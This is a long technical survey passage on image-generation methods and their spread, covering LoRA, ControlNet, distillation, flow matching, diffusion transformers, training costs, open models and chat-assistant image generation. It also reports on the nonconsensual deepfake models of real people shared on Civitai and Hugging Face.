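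Memory was the main obstacle to fine-tuning at home. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient. For the 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, at four bytes per number, this comes to nearly 14 gigabytes before counting any image data. A graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory could run the model but not fine-tune it this way. Fine-tuning on each new subject also produced another file of several gigabytes.

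### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces both costs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it at Microsoft for language models. They suspected that fine-tuning changes a network in a fairly simple way, so that a few numbers could describe the change to a large table of weights. LoRA therefore freezes the original table, W₀, and adds the product of two thin ones:

W = W₀ + BA

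If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. If r = 1, B is the column (2, 0, 1) and A is the row (1, 3, 0), their product is a table with the rows (2, 6, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The six numbers in B and A determine all nine in the table, but every row has to be a multiple of A. With r = 4, every row is a weighted sum of A's four rows.

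The saving grows with the size of the layer. A 768 × 768 layer has 589,824 weights. A rank-4 addition to it has 768 × 4 + 4 × 768 = 6,144, or about 1% as many. Adam keeps running averages only for these added weights.

B starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and training begins from the unchanged model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. After training, a program can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its normal speed. It can later subtract BA and add a different product.

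With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Quality matched or beat full fine-tuning in most of their tests. None of those tests involved pictures, but in December 2022 the programmer Simo Ryu published code that applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion, and hobbyists soon adopted it. Their files, also called LoRAs, could be as small as a few megabytes.

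LoRA training still requires a good graphics card when the model is large. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) looked at public guides for Flux, an open-weight model released in August 2024. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, was founded by several of Stable Diffusion's developers. The guides suggested using 20 to 30 images, and one video advertised training in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The paper calls this consumer hardware, but only the most expensive gaming cards had that much memory.

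### ControlNet

Fine-tuning teaches a model what something looks like but gives little control over where it appears. The exact angle of a dancer's arms, for example, is much easier to show with a stick figure than to describe in a prompt. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets Stable Diffusion follow a sketch, a pose, a depth map (an image that records how far away each point is) or several other kinds of guide.

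ControlNet locks the original network and makes a trainable copy of part of it. In Stable Diffusion, the copy covers 13 of the U-Net's 25 blocks: the 12 that shrink the image and the one in the middle. For a single block, the calculation is

y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

where x is the block's usual input, F the locked block, F′ the copy and c the features of the user's guide. Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", layers that multiply the values at each position by learned weights, all of which start at zero. At first they output nothing, so y = F(x) and the model draws exactly as before.

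Layers that start at zero can still learn. If a layer computes w × h with w = 0, its output is zero, but the slope of the output with respect to w is h. The copy already produces useful features, so h is generally not zero and the first update can change w. When Zhang and colleagues started these layers with ordinary random weights instead, results fell to about the level of a much simpler network, apparently because the early noise had damaged the copy.

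Developers can make training examples automatically by running edge, pose or depth detectors on ordinary photographs. Zhang's team also blanked half the prompts so that the copy would learn to recognise objects from the guide alone. The model usually began to follow the guide quite suddenly, within 10,000 training steps.

One test compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 2 that take depth maps as input. Stability AI trained its version with more than 12 million images and thousands of GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet with 200,000 images in five days on one RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card. After studying examples from both, 12 people tried to tell which model had made each of 200 new pictures. They were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

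Control was still imperfect. One test used maps of labelled regions, such as sky and road, to guide the pictures. Another network then labelled the regions in the finished pictures. Their overlap with the intended regions averaged 0.35, against 0.58 for real photographs.

Few users had to train a ControlNet themselves. A trained one also worked with many models that others had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, so a user could combine a downloaded comic-book style with a downloaded pose control and supply only a stick figure showing the pose.

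The reported requirements come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Method | What training changes | Images | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One word vector | 3–5 | 5,000 steps on two V100s |
| DreamBooth | All layers | 3–5, plus about 1,000 generated | 5 minutes on one A100 |
| LoRA for Flux | Pairs of thin matrices | 20–30 | From about 15 minutes, with 24 GB of memory |
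| ControlNet for depth | A copy of about half the network | 200,000 | 5 days on one RTX 3090 Ti |

### Reference pictures instead of training

By 2025, newer models could do some of this without any training. With Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a user can upload one photograph of a dog and ask for the same dog on a beach. Kontext encodes the photograph as tokens and places them in the same sequence as the new picture's tokens, so its attention layers can use the photograph at every sampling step.

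Giving a model a reference picture replaces many uses of textual inversion and DreamBooth, and some uses of ControlNet, since the picture can be a sketch. Fine-tuning still makes sense for a style that takes dozens of examples to convey, a character who has to look the same in hundreds of pictures, or a subject that hosted services don't allow.

### Sharing sites

Most people who used fine-tuned models had not trained them. Free programs such as AUTOMATIC1111's Stable Diffusion web UI, from 2022, and ComfyUI, from 2023, let users load models and LoRAs without writing code. Hugging Face hosted the main models and many variants. Civitai, which opened in November 2022, specialised in image models and displayed sample pictures with each one. It also let users run models online.

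By November 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). The study covered 4,847 "bounties", requests for which users offered payment, from October 2023 to January 2025. LoRAs accounted for 2,984 of these, about twice as many as finished images. The average payment was five or six dollars, so people without the skill or hardware to train a LoRA could commission one cheaply.

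About 48% of the requests involved sexual or other adult content, and 30% were mainly about fictional characters. In total, 323 requests were for real people, including 24 of the adult requests. Of the 323, 289 were for women and 31 for men.

### Models of real people

To measure how many models of real people were available to download, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's programming interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They did not generate images with the models. They found 34,439 models, four-fifths of them LoRAs, with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022.

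The team manually checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face to see whom they depicted. Just over 2,000 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Ghosh and colleagues later applied the 96% to all of the nearly 35,000 models, although the study had not measured the share across all of them. The true share is probably still high, because 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women.

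The counts may overstate or understate how widely people made and used these models. Uploaders may have used the tag wrongly, and one person can download hundreds of models. But the counts exclude models that people kept private, and each download can produce any number of pictures. Not every model was meant for sexual images, although 14.5% carried the tag "sexy" and others had descriptions that hinted at such uses.

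The study does show how widely the ability had spread. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, but about half of the accounts had uploaded just one. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai's rules banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models of them, as long as the sample pictures on the site were acceptable. In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, though some continued to appear.

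404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai had lost its card processor and would pause card payments from 23 May 2025. That month Civitai broadened its ban to cover all models of real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to new laws and pressure from payment processors. Its rival Tensor.Art announced a "temporary" restriction on celebrity models.

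Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. This is more than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had found, probably because people had uploaded more in 2025 and had not tagged them all. But users had already made copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, which did not respond to its questions.

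By 2026, abusers no longer needed a model trained on a particular person. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven of them undressed a woman in a photograph on request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the tools it audited. These tools work from a single photograph and run in a browser, so their users need neither a training set nor a graphics card.

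## Fewer steps and cheaper training

In 2022, making a picture with Stable Diffusion usually took 25 to 50 sampling steps, and guidance doubled the number of passes through the network. The few seconds this took on a good graphics card were tolerable for a single picture, but generating a billion pictures this way would be expensive. Researchers have since cut both the number of passes and the computation needed to train a model. Developers of the largest open models have used much of the saved computation to run bigger networks.

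### Training a fast model to copy a slow one

The first large reductions came from distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to reproduce the results of a slow "teacher" model. In *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2022), Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho at Google trained a student to do in one step what its teacher did in two. Their method runs the teacher for two DDIM steps, calculates the single step that would reach the same result, and trains the student to take it. The student then becomes the next teacher, so each round halves the number of steps. Eleven rounds reduce 8,192 steps to four.

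After distillation, the model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 2.57 with eight sampling steps, 3.00 with four, 4.51 with two and 9.12 with one. DDPM had needed 1,000 steps to reach 3.17. All the rounds of distillation together took no longer than training the original model.

Estimating the noise, as DDPM does, causes large errors when the input is almost pure noise, and a one-step student has no later steps to correct them. Salimans and Ho therefore had the network predict the picture itself, or a mixture of picture and noise. Later work also trained a student to reproduce the guided result in one pass through the network instead of two, which halves the computation even if the number of steps stays the same.

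Yang Song and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in *Consistency Models* (2023). With DDIM, each starting noise leads along a fixed path to one finished picture. A consistency model, f, jumps from any point on the path to its end:

f(x_t, t) = x_0 for every t on the same path

Training takes two neighbouring points on a path and penalises any difference between f's outputs for them. Because f could satisfy this by returning the same grey square for every input, the design forces it to return a clean image unchanged. The outputs are then correct at the clean end of the path, and agreement between neighbours gradually extends this back to pure noise.

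The distilled consistency models scored 3.55 on CIFAR-10 and 6.20 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels in one step. Adding some noise to the result and running the network again improved these scores to 2.93 and 4.70. Later in 2023, another team applied the method to Stable Diffusion's latent codes. Their model took only 32 hours of A100 time to train and produced usable pictures of 768 by 768 pixels in two to four steps.

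One-step students still tended to produce blurry pictures, because a student that can't match its teacher exactly produces an average of possible pictures. Axel Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI addressed this in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) by bringing back the GAN's discriminator. The student starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model and makes a picture in one to four steps, which the discriminator then judges. During training, noise is also added to the picture, the teacher removes it, and the student is penalised for differences from the teacher's version. Because the student can already make pictures when adversarial training starts, it skips the stage in which early GANs had the most to learn.

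The result was SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the SDXL model that Stability AI had released in July 2023. It made a 512-by-512-pixel picture in 207 milliseconds on an A100, including processing the prompt and decoding the image. In the company's tests, people preferred SDXL Turbo's four-step pictures to SDXL's 50-step ones. But SDXL Turbo's pictures had a fixed size, and it couldn't produce legible text. In 2024, Black Forest Labs used a related method for FLUX.1 [schnell], which needs one to four steps.

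Distillation is now routine. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a model in two versions, a base model that takes 50 steps and a distilled one that takes 16. On NVIDIA's GB300, a data-centre chip, the base model makes a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 1.7 seconds and the distilled one in 0.55 seconds. The distilled model is about three times as fast, almost exactly in proportion to the reduction in steps.

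### Straighter paths

Flow matching changes the path between noise and picture instead of copying an existing model. Two teams introduced it independently in 2022, one of them under the name rectified flow. It mixes the picture x_0 and the noise e in a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) × x_0 + t × e

At t = 0 this is the picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, which is how fast x_t changes as t increases. On a straight line the velocity is constant:

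v = e − x_0

For a pixel with x_0 = 0.8 and e = −0.5, the velocity is −1.3. If the network predicted this velocity exactly at t = 1, one step back along the line would give −0.5 − (−1.3) = 0.8, the original pixel value. DDPM mixes the picture and noise using square-root weights, so the path is an arc even for a single picture, and a long step along the arc's initial direction ends in the wrong place.

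The same noisy image could come from many different pictures, however, so the network learns the average of their velocities. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* that this makes the sampling path curve, even when every training line is straight and the network learns the average perfectly.

Suppose a pixel is 0.8 in half of the training images and −0.8 in the other half, and the starting noise is 0.5. The noise is unrelated to the picture, so the best prediction at t = 1 is the noise minus the average pixel, or 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. One full step subtracts this and gives 0, a mid-grey found in neither kind of image. With two steps, the program stops halfway, at 0.25. That value is slightly more likely to come from a bright image, so the network adjusts its prediction and the pixel ends at 0.30. With four steps it ends at 0.80.

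Rectified flow can straighten the path further by retraining. The first model makes a picture from each of many random noises, and the program then trains a second model on straight lines between each noise and its picture. In the example, the noise 0.5 is now always paired with 0.8, so the network can learn the velocity −0.3 from the start. InstaFlow, a 2023 project, did this with Stable Diffusion and then distilled the result. Stable Diffusion took 0.88 seconds for 25 steps and had an FID of 20.1 on 5,000 COCO captions. InstaFlow took 0.09 seconds for one step and had an FID of 23.3. The extra training took 199 A100-days, or about 4,800 GPU-hours.

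### Transformers in place of the U-Net

Until 2022, most diffusion models used a U-Net. William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced it with a transformer in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). Their diffusion transformer, or DiT, takes the latent code of a 256-by-256-pixel image, a grid of 32 by 32 positions, and cuts it into 256 squares of 2 by 2 positions, each of which becomes a token. The tokens hold ordinary numbers rather than choices from a fixed list, and the transformer processes them all at once at every sampling step. The image's category and the noise level determine how each layer scales and shifts its values.

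The main attraction was that quality improved predictably with computation. With these squares, after 400,000 training steps and without guidance, the FID on ImageNet was 68.4 for the smallest network and 43.5, 23.3 and 19.5 for successively larger ones. Larger squares reduced computation by producing fewer tokens, but the results were worse even though the number of weights hardly changed. After much longer training and with guidance, the largest model reached an FID of 2.27, compared with 3.60 for the latent diffusion model of 2021.

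Stable Diffusion 3, which Stability AI announced in February 2024, combined a transformer with rectified flow. The model places text and image tokens in one sequence, so attention runs in both directions between them, but it uses separate weights for each kind. Patrick Esser and colleagues also spent more of the training on the middle noise levels, where the task is hardest, because at either extreme the best prediction is close to a simple average.

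They trained versions with 800 million to 8 billion weights. Cutting the steps from 50 to 5 lowered CLIP's score for the match between picture and prompt by 4.3% in a small version and 2.7% in the largest. Bigger networks therefore needed fewer steps, which offset some of their extra computation. Even so, an early version of the largest network took 34 seconds to make a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture in 50 steps on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. FLUX.1, from several of the same researchers, had 12 billion weights. Wu and colleagues count the change from diffusion to flow matching among the main technical causes of recent progress.

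### One step without a teacher

Distillation needs a finished slow model to copy, but MeanFlow, the method of Geng and colleagues, trains a one-step model from scratch. Its network predicts the average velocity between two times as well as the velocity at a single moment. In the two-image example, the velocity at the start is 0.5, which points the wrong way. Over the whole path, the pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.8, so the average velocity is −0.3. Subtracting that from the starting value gives 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 in a single step.

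Computing that average directly would mean simulating the whole path for every training example. We can avoid this by starting from the definition, in which the average velocity times the elapsed time equals the total movement:

(t − r) × u = ∫ v, from r to t

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and rearranging gives

u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

The right-hand side contains only the velocity at one moment, which is already known during training, and the rate at which the network's output changes along the path. Calculating that rate added less than 20% to the training time. Guidance can also be built into the training target, so sampling doesn't need a second pass.

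MeanFlow reached an FID of 3.43 in one step and 2.20 in two on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. DiT took 250 steps, with two network passes each, to reach 2.27. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) soon lowered the FID of a small version of MeanFlow from 6.17 to 4.09 by changing the training objective, the handling of guidance and the way the category enters the network.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, dispensed with the path from noise to picture. Their W-Flow takes a batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones and computes a low-cost way to match the two batches. Each generated picture x then gets a direction of movement:

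V(x) = (average of the real pictures matched to x) − (average of the generated pictures matched to x)

The program moves each generated picture slightly in its own direction, then trains the generator to produce the moved version from the same random numbers. The matching must use every real picture in the batch, so the generator can't do well by repeating one kind of image, as a GAN could. Once the generated and real distributions are the same, the two averages cancel and the pictures stop moving. The largest W-Flow model scored 1.29, a record for one-step models in May 2026, and generated images about 100 times faster than multi-step models with similar scores.

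| Method, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 | Sampling steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiT | 250 | 2.27 |
| SiT (DiT's network with a straight path) | 250 | 2.06 |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 3.43 |
| MeanFlow | 2 | 2.20 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | 1.72 |
| CrossFlow | 1 | 1.62 |
| W-Flow | 1 | 1.29 |

GANs had already reached similar quality in one step. The best GAN listed by Tselepi and colleagues scored 2.32. MeanFlow did not beat that score in one step, but its successors did. All these scores come from a test with 1,000 category names. Following a 60-word prompt is harder, and Black Forest Labs' distilled model of October 2026 still used 16 steps.

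### Replacing the autoencoder

In latent diffusion, the decoder limits the detail in every picture, so some researchers have tried to replace the autoencoder. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Boyang Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen image-recognition network as the encoder and trained only a decoder to go with it. The encoder's codes contain more information about what a picture shows than those of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which makes them easier for a diffusion model to learn. With guidance, the diffusion model reached an FID of 1.13, though it used many sampling steps.

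*CrossFlow* (2026) keeps an encoder for training but generates pixels directly, without a separate decoder. Its results still depend heavily on the encoder. A small version scored 2.54 with an encoder designed to align with a recognition network, 3.81 with FLUX.2's encoder and 4.08 with Stable Diffusion's.

Other researchers have returned to generating pixels directly. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) divides the picture into 256 patches and generates it in one pass, without an autoencoder. At 64 by 64 pixels, a network that predicted the average velocity scored 3.82, and one that predicted a clean image scored 3.80. At 256 by 256, where each patch holds 768 numbers instead of 48, the velocity network did much worse, scoring 164.89 against 9.56 for the clean-image network. Velocity includes noise, which has no pattern, so the network has to carry all 768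 numbers through every layer. A clean patch is much more orderly, so the network needs less room to represent it.

### What the training figures count

Several teams have reported training a text-to-image model for a small fraction of what Stable Diffusion cost in 2022:

| Model | GPU-hours | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | 150,000 (A100) | $300,000–600,000 |
| Würstchen (2023) | 24,602 (A100) | – |
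| PixArt-α (2023) | about 18,000 (A100) | $28,400 |
| *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) | about 500 (H100) | $1,890 |
| Z-Image (2025) | 314,000 (H800) | about $630,000 |

Würstchen reduced computation by compressing images more than Stable Diffusion did. It represents a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image as a 24-by-24 grid, shrinking each side by a factor of about 42, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion. Rombach and colleagues had found that a factor of 32 lost too much information. Würstchen avoids this by using a second diffusion model to restore the detail. Its developers also relied on a ready-made text encoder and a recognition network trained on ImageNet.

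PixArt-α started from a DiT already trained to generate images of ImageNet categories, so its team mainly had to train it to follow text. They also replaced many short, careless web captions with detailed ones written by another model, so PixArt-α learned more from each image. The training set had about 25 million images. The $28,400 cost assumes about $1.57 per GPU-hour. At the $4 rate used in the higher estimate for Stable Diffusion, the same run would cost about $72,000, still far less than that estimate. Neither figure includes the earlier training of the text encoder, the autoencoder or the captioning model.

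Vikash Sehwag and colleagues went further in *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), training a model with 1.16 billion weights for $1,890, in 2.6 days on eight H100 GPUs. For most of the run, the large network processed only a quarter of each picture's patches. A small network first mixed information between patches, so the remaining patches still reflected the missing ones. The model's FID on COCO was 12.7, worse than PixArt-α's 7.32. Its 37 million training images included many made by other image generators, so the $1,890 depends on systems that cost far more to train. Like the other figures, it also leaves out failed runs, salaries and data collection.

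A group without a large company's budget can use these methods to train a respectable model if others have published the parts, but the strongest models are still expensive to train. Alibaba's Z-Image, one of the best open models of late 2025, cost about as much as the higher estimate for Stable Diffusion, and it was trained on H800s, which are faster than A100s. Wu and colleagues attribute recent gains increasingly to selecting and recaptioning data and to further training on human preferences, and the price of GPU time covers only part of that work.

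### Open models and home computers

The original Stable Diffusion fit on a gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, but many of its successors are much larger. The table lists the memory needed for the image network's weights alone, at two bytes per weight. Text encoders, which can have billions of weights, need additional memory.

| Model | Released | Weights | Memory | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
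| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 20 billion | 40 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | 64 GB | Non-commercial |
| Z-Image | November 2025 | 6 billion | 12 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Krea 2 | June 2026 | 12.9 billion | 26 GB | Krea's own |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | 11.2 GB | FLUX Kommunity License |
| MiniMax H3-Image | November 2026 | 33.1 billion | 66 GB | Excludes four markets |

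Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that permits commercial use. The other licences vary, and people who can download a model aren't always allowed to use it. Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, calls Krea's licence permissive. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reports that H3-Image's licence prohibits use in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, NVIDIA released its first image model, which has 30 billion weights and generates pictures token by token, in November 2026 for non-commercial research and evaluation only.

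Caijing's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026) describes H3-Image, from the Chinese company MiniMax, as a diffusion transformer with 50 layers, made by removing the audio part of MiniMax's video model H3. MiniMax advertises that it generates an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in under 10 seconds, but Zhang (2026), in *实测 MiniMax H3 Image*, measured 10 to 20 seconds. An image that size has 64 times as many pixels as Stable Diffusion's standard output. Even at one byte per weight, though, the network would take up 33 gigabytes of memory, too much for any gaming card except possibly the most expensive.

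Software can run a model that doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory by keeping most of the weights in the computer's main memory and moving them to the card as needed, but this is slower. Rob and Rolland (2026), in *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI*, report that H3-Image's parent video model runs on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021. The same approach would probably work for H3-Image.

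Smaller models have improved enough to make this unnecessary for many people. The distilled Z-Image needs eight steps and fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on cards with 8 gigabytes when each weight is stored in one byte, and makes a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture in under 9 seconds on an RTX 4070 or about 4 seconds on an RTX 5090. Stable Diffusion first needed roughly the same amount of memory to make pictures with a quarter as many pixels. Klein can also edit pictures and work from up to ten reference images.

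In its own test, run almost a month before H3-Image came out, Black Forest Labs ranked Klein first among the open models it compared, ahead of Krea 2 and the 7-billion-weight Qwen-Image 2.1. Klein's lead of 91 rating points over the older FLUX.2 [klein] 9B means people would prefer its picture about 63% of the time. A strong open model therefore still fits on an ordinary gaming computer, though the largest ones fit only with workarounds that slow them down. As in 2022, a laptop without a suitable graphics card is not enough to use most of these models comfortably.

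## Image generation inside chat assistants

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, that could make pictures itself. Since October 2023, ChatGPT had written a prompt for each request and passed it to DALL·E 3, a separate diffusion model, so anything the prompt left out was lost. If a user uploaded a photograph of a cat and asked for a hat on its head, ChatGPT could only describe the cat to DALL·E 3, which drew a different one. The AI newsletter Interconnects mentions users who asked for no elephants and got elephants, probably because the rewritten prompt still contained the word.

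OpenAI showed examples of images generated by GPT-4o in May 2024. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison (2025) points out that the company took more than ten months to release the feature, and that Google's Gemini had it first.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the risks of GPT-4o's image generator, describes it as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", unlike DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. OpenAI did not explain what the model predicts or how its predictions become pixels. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* also lists the number of weights, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

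OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) includes a sample picture that hints at how the model might work. In it, a woman is writing on a whiteboard. Her notes propose a single transformer for text, pixels and sound, and list some drawbacks and fixes. One fix is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". A diagram in the corner runs from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels.

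According to the notes, a decoder might also help because different kinds of data carry very different amounts of information per item. A transformer that predicted every pixel would use as much computation on each pixel of a plaster wall as on each word of a sentence, so it makes sense to leave fine texture to a decoder.

Outsiders have mostly reached the same conclusion. Interconnects reported a best guess that GPT-4o first generates patches from top left to bottom right, and that a diffusion model then starts from this rough picture instead of random noise. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) tested the idea by training a classifier to distinguish images made by a diffusion model from those made by an autoregressive model that works from coarse to fine. The classifier labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion, but it had only those two options, and a separate program for enlarging pictures might leave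 similar traces. Together with the whiteboard, the test makes a diffusion decoder likely for the 2025 model, but it is little evidence about later ones. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues still called their discussion of closed systems "a speculative reading".

### How published systems combine text and pictures

Meta's Chameleon, from May 2024, represents text and images as a single sequence of tokens. An autoencoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes that are added to the language model's vocabulary. The model then learns to predict the next token, whether it represents text or part of an image. The first DALL·E did this for a caption followed by one image, but Chameleon can mix text and images in any order, so it can also answer questions about a photograph or illustrate its own reply.

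Chameleon's tokens preserve small lettering poorly, as the first DALL·E's did. Emu3, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2024, represents a picture of the same size with 4,096 tokens, each chosen from 32,768 codes. That gives it 61,440 bits per picture, compared with Chameleon's 13,312. But it has to predict four times as many tokens, and each layer's attention makes about 16 times as many comparisons within the picture.

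Transfusion, another Meta project of 2024, trains one transformer with two losses:

loss = error in predicting the next text token + λ × error in estimating the noise in image patches

Its researchers set λ to 5. The patches hold ordinary numbers instead of codes from a list, so nothing is lost by rounding them to the nearest code. The model makes an illustrated answer in four steps:

1. It generates text one token at a time until it produces a marker that opens a picture.
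2. The program adds a block of patches filled with random noise.
3. The same transformer removes the noise from all the patches over many sampling steps. Each patch can draw on the earlier text and on every other patch in the picture.
4. The program closes the picture, and the model continues with text.

Meta's researchers compared Transfusion with Chameleon, using models of equal size and the same data. Transfusion reached Chameleon's FID with about 3% of the computation, and it also needed less computation to learn text. This is strong evidence against using one token stream for both text and images, although the comparison covered only 256-by-256-pixel images.

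A third design, the closest to the one on OpenAI's whiteboard, uses a language model to plan the picture and a diffusion model to render it. GLM-Image, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in January 2026, works this way. Its language model, which has 9 billion weights, first produces about 256 tokens as a rough layout, then 1,000 to 4,000 more for the full-size picture. Guided by these tokens, a diffusion transformer with 7 billion weights removes noise from a latent code, and a decoder turns the code into pixels.

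DALL·E 2 divided the work similarly, but it compressed the plan into a single CLIP embedding, which often failed to record which colour belonged to which object. A sequence of tokens can represent each part of the picture separately, but GLM-Image still uses a small additional encoder to give the diffusion model the spelling of any words it must draw.

Qwen-Image, Alibaba's open model of 2025, connects its language model and image generator more loosely. A language model that can also read images turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion transformer makes the whole picture from them without image tokens. For editing, the language model extracts what the user's photograph shows, while a VAE's encoder preserves its exact appearance.

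### What improved

The most visible improvement was in lettering, which DALL·E 2 had jumbled. OpenAI's launch examples for GPT-4o included a street pole covered in parking signs, one of which banned witches from parking their brooms in Zone C. A language model has learned spelling from large amounts of text, and its attention layers can use the exact words of the request as it produces each part of a sign.

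GPT-4o could also handle more objects in one picture. OpenAI put the limit at 10 to 20, compared with five to eight for other systems, and showed a grid of 16 that included a red triangle, a blue and white giraffe and an orange cat in a black baseball cap. By December 2025, OpenAI was demonstrating GPT Image 1.5 with a grid of 36. *GPT-ImgEval*, an independent study, gives GPT-4o 0.84 out of 1 on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check pictures made from short prompts. DALL·E 3 had scored 0.67. GPT-4o did worst at giving each of two objects the colour named in the prompt, scoring 0.61.

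OpenAI labelled many of its launch pictures with the number of attempts made. The cat in a detective hat was the only attempt, the grid was the best of five, and a diagram of a vehicle with triangular wheels was the best of about 16. The number of attempts matters for judging reliability because a model that succeeds only a quarter of the time will produce at least one good picture in eight attempts about 90% of the time.

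Conversation made editing much easier. In one example, a user added a hat to a picture of a cat, turned the cat into a video game character, widened the picture and asked for a menu screen, each with an ordinary sentence. Earlier pictures and reference photographs stay in the conversation, so the model can use them directly when it makes the next picture. The model can also use what it has learned from text. For example, OpenAI gave it a short program for displaying a 3D banner and asked for a picture of what the code meant.

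Faces or backgrounds can shift over repeated edits, because the model may generate the whole picture again to change one part of it. Both OpenAI and Google have advertised more consistent edits in successive releases, which suggests that users kept running into the problem. Wu and colleagues still list editing over several steps and preserving a character's identity among the tasks current systems fail at.

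Autoregression was probably not the only cause of these improvements. Qwen-Image renders English and Chinese text well, although it generates images with a diffusion model. Like GLM-Image, and presumably GPT-4o, it uses a capable language model to process the request. Better captions and further training on human preferences also helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects in GPT-4o.

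### The Studio Ghibli pictures

Within a day of the launch, people were uploading family photographs, film stills and memes and asking ChatGPT to redraw them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. They needed only an image and a one-sentence request, whereas a year earlier they would have needed a suitable LoRA, a ControlNet to preserve the poses and a program to run them.

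Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait. The company delayed the feature for free users and limited requests, and Altman said its GPUs were "melting". On 31 March he reported that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. The White House also used the style in a picture mocking a weeping woman whom immigration officers had arrested.

Many people responded by sharing a clip from a 2016 documentary in which Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, calls a computer-generated animation of a crawling, zombie-like figure "an insult to life itself". The clip is therefore only indirect evidence of what he thought of the new pictures.

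In the system card, OpenAI described its approach to artists as conservative and said it had started refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. It told reporters that it still allowed the styles of whole studios. Miyazaki was alive and had directed many of Ghibli's best-known films, so the rule did little to protect his style, which users could still request by naming the studio.

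### From GPT Image 1 to Nano Banana 2.1

OpenAI opened the generator to developers in April 2025 under the name gpt-image-1. Google's answer came in August. It was officially called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but most people know it by its nickname, Nano Banana. Staniul (2026), in *Nano Banana API Pricing (2026)*, describes it as best known for keeping characters consistent and combining several pictures. The two companies have released new versions every few months since:

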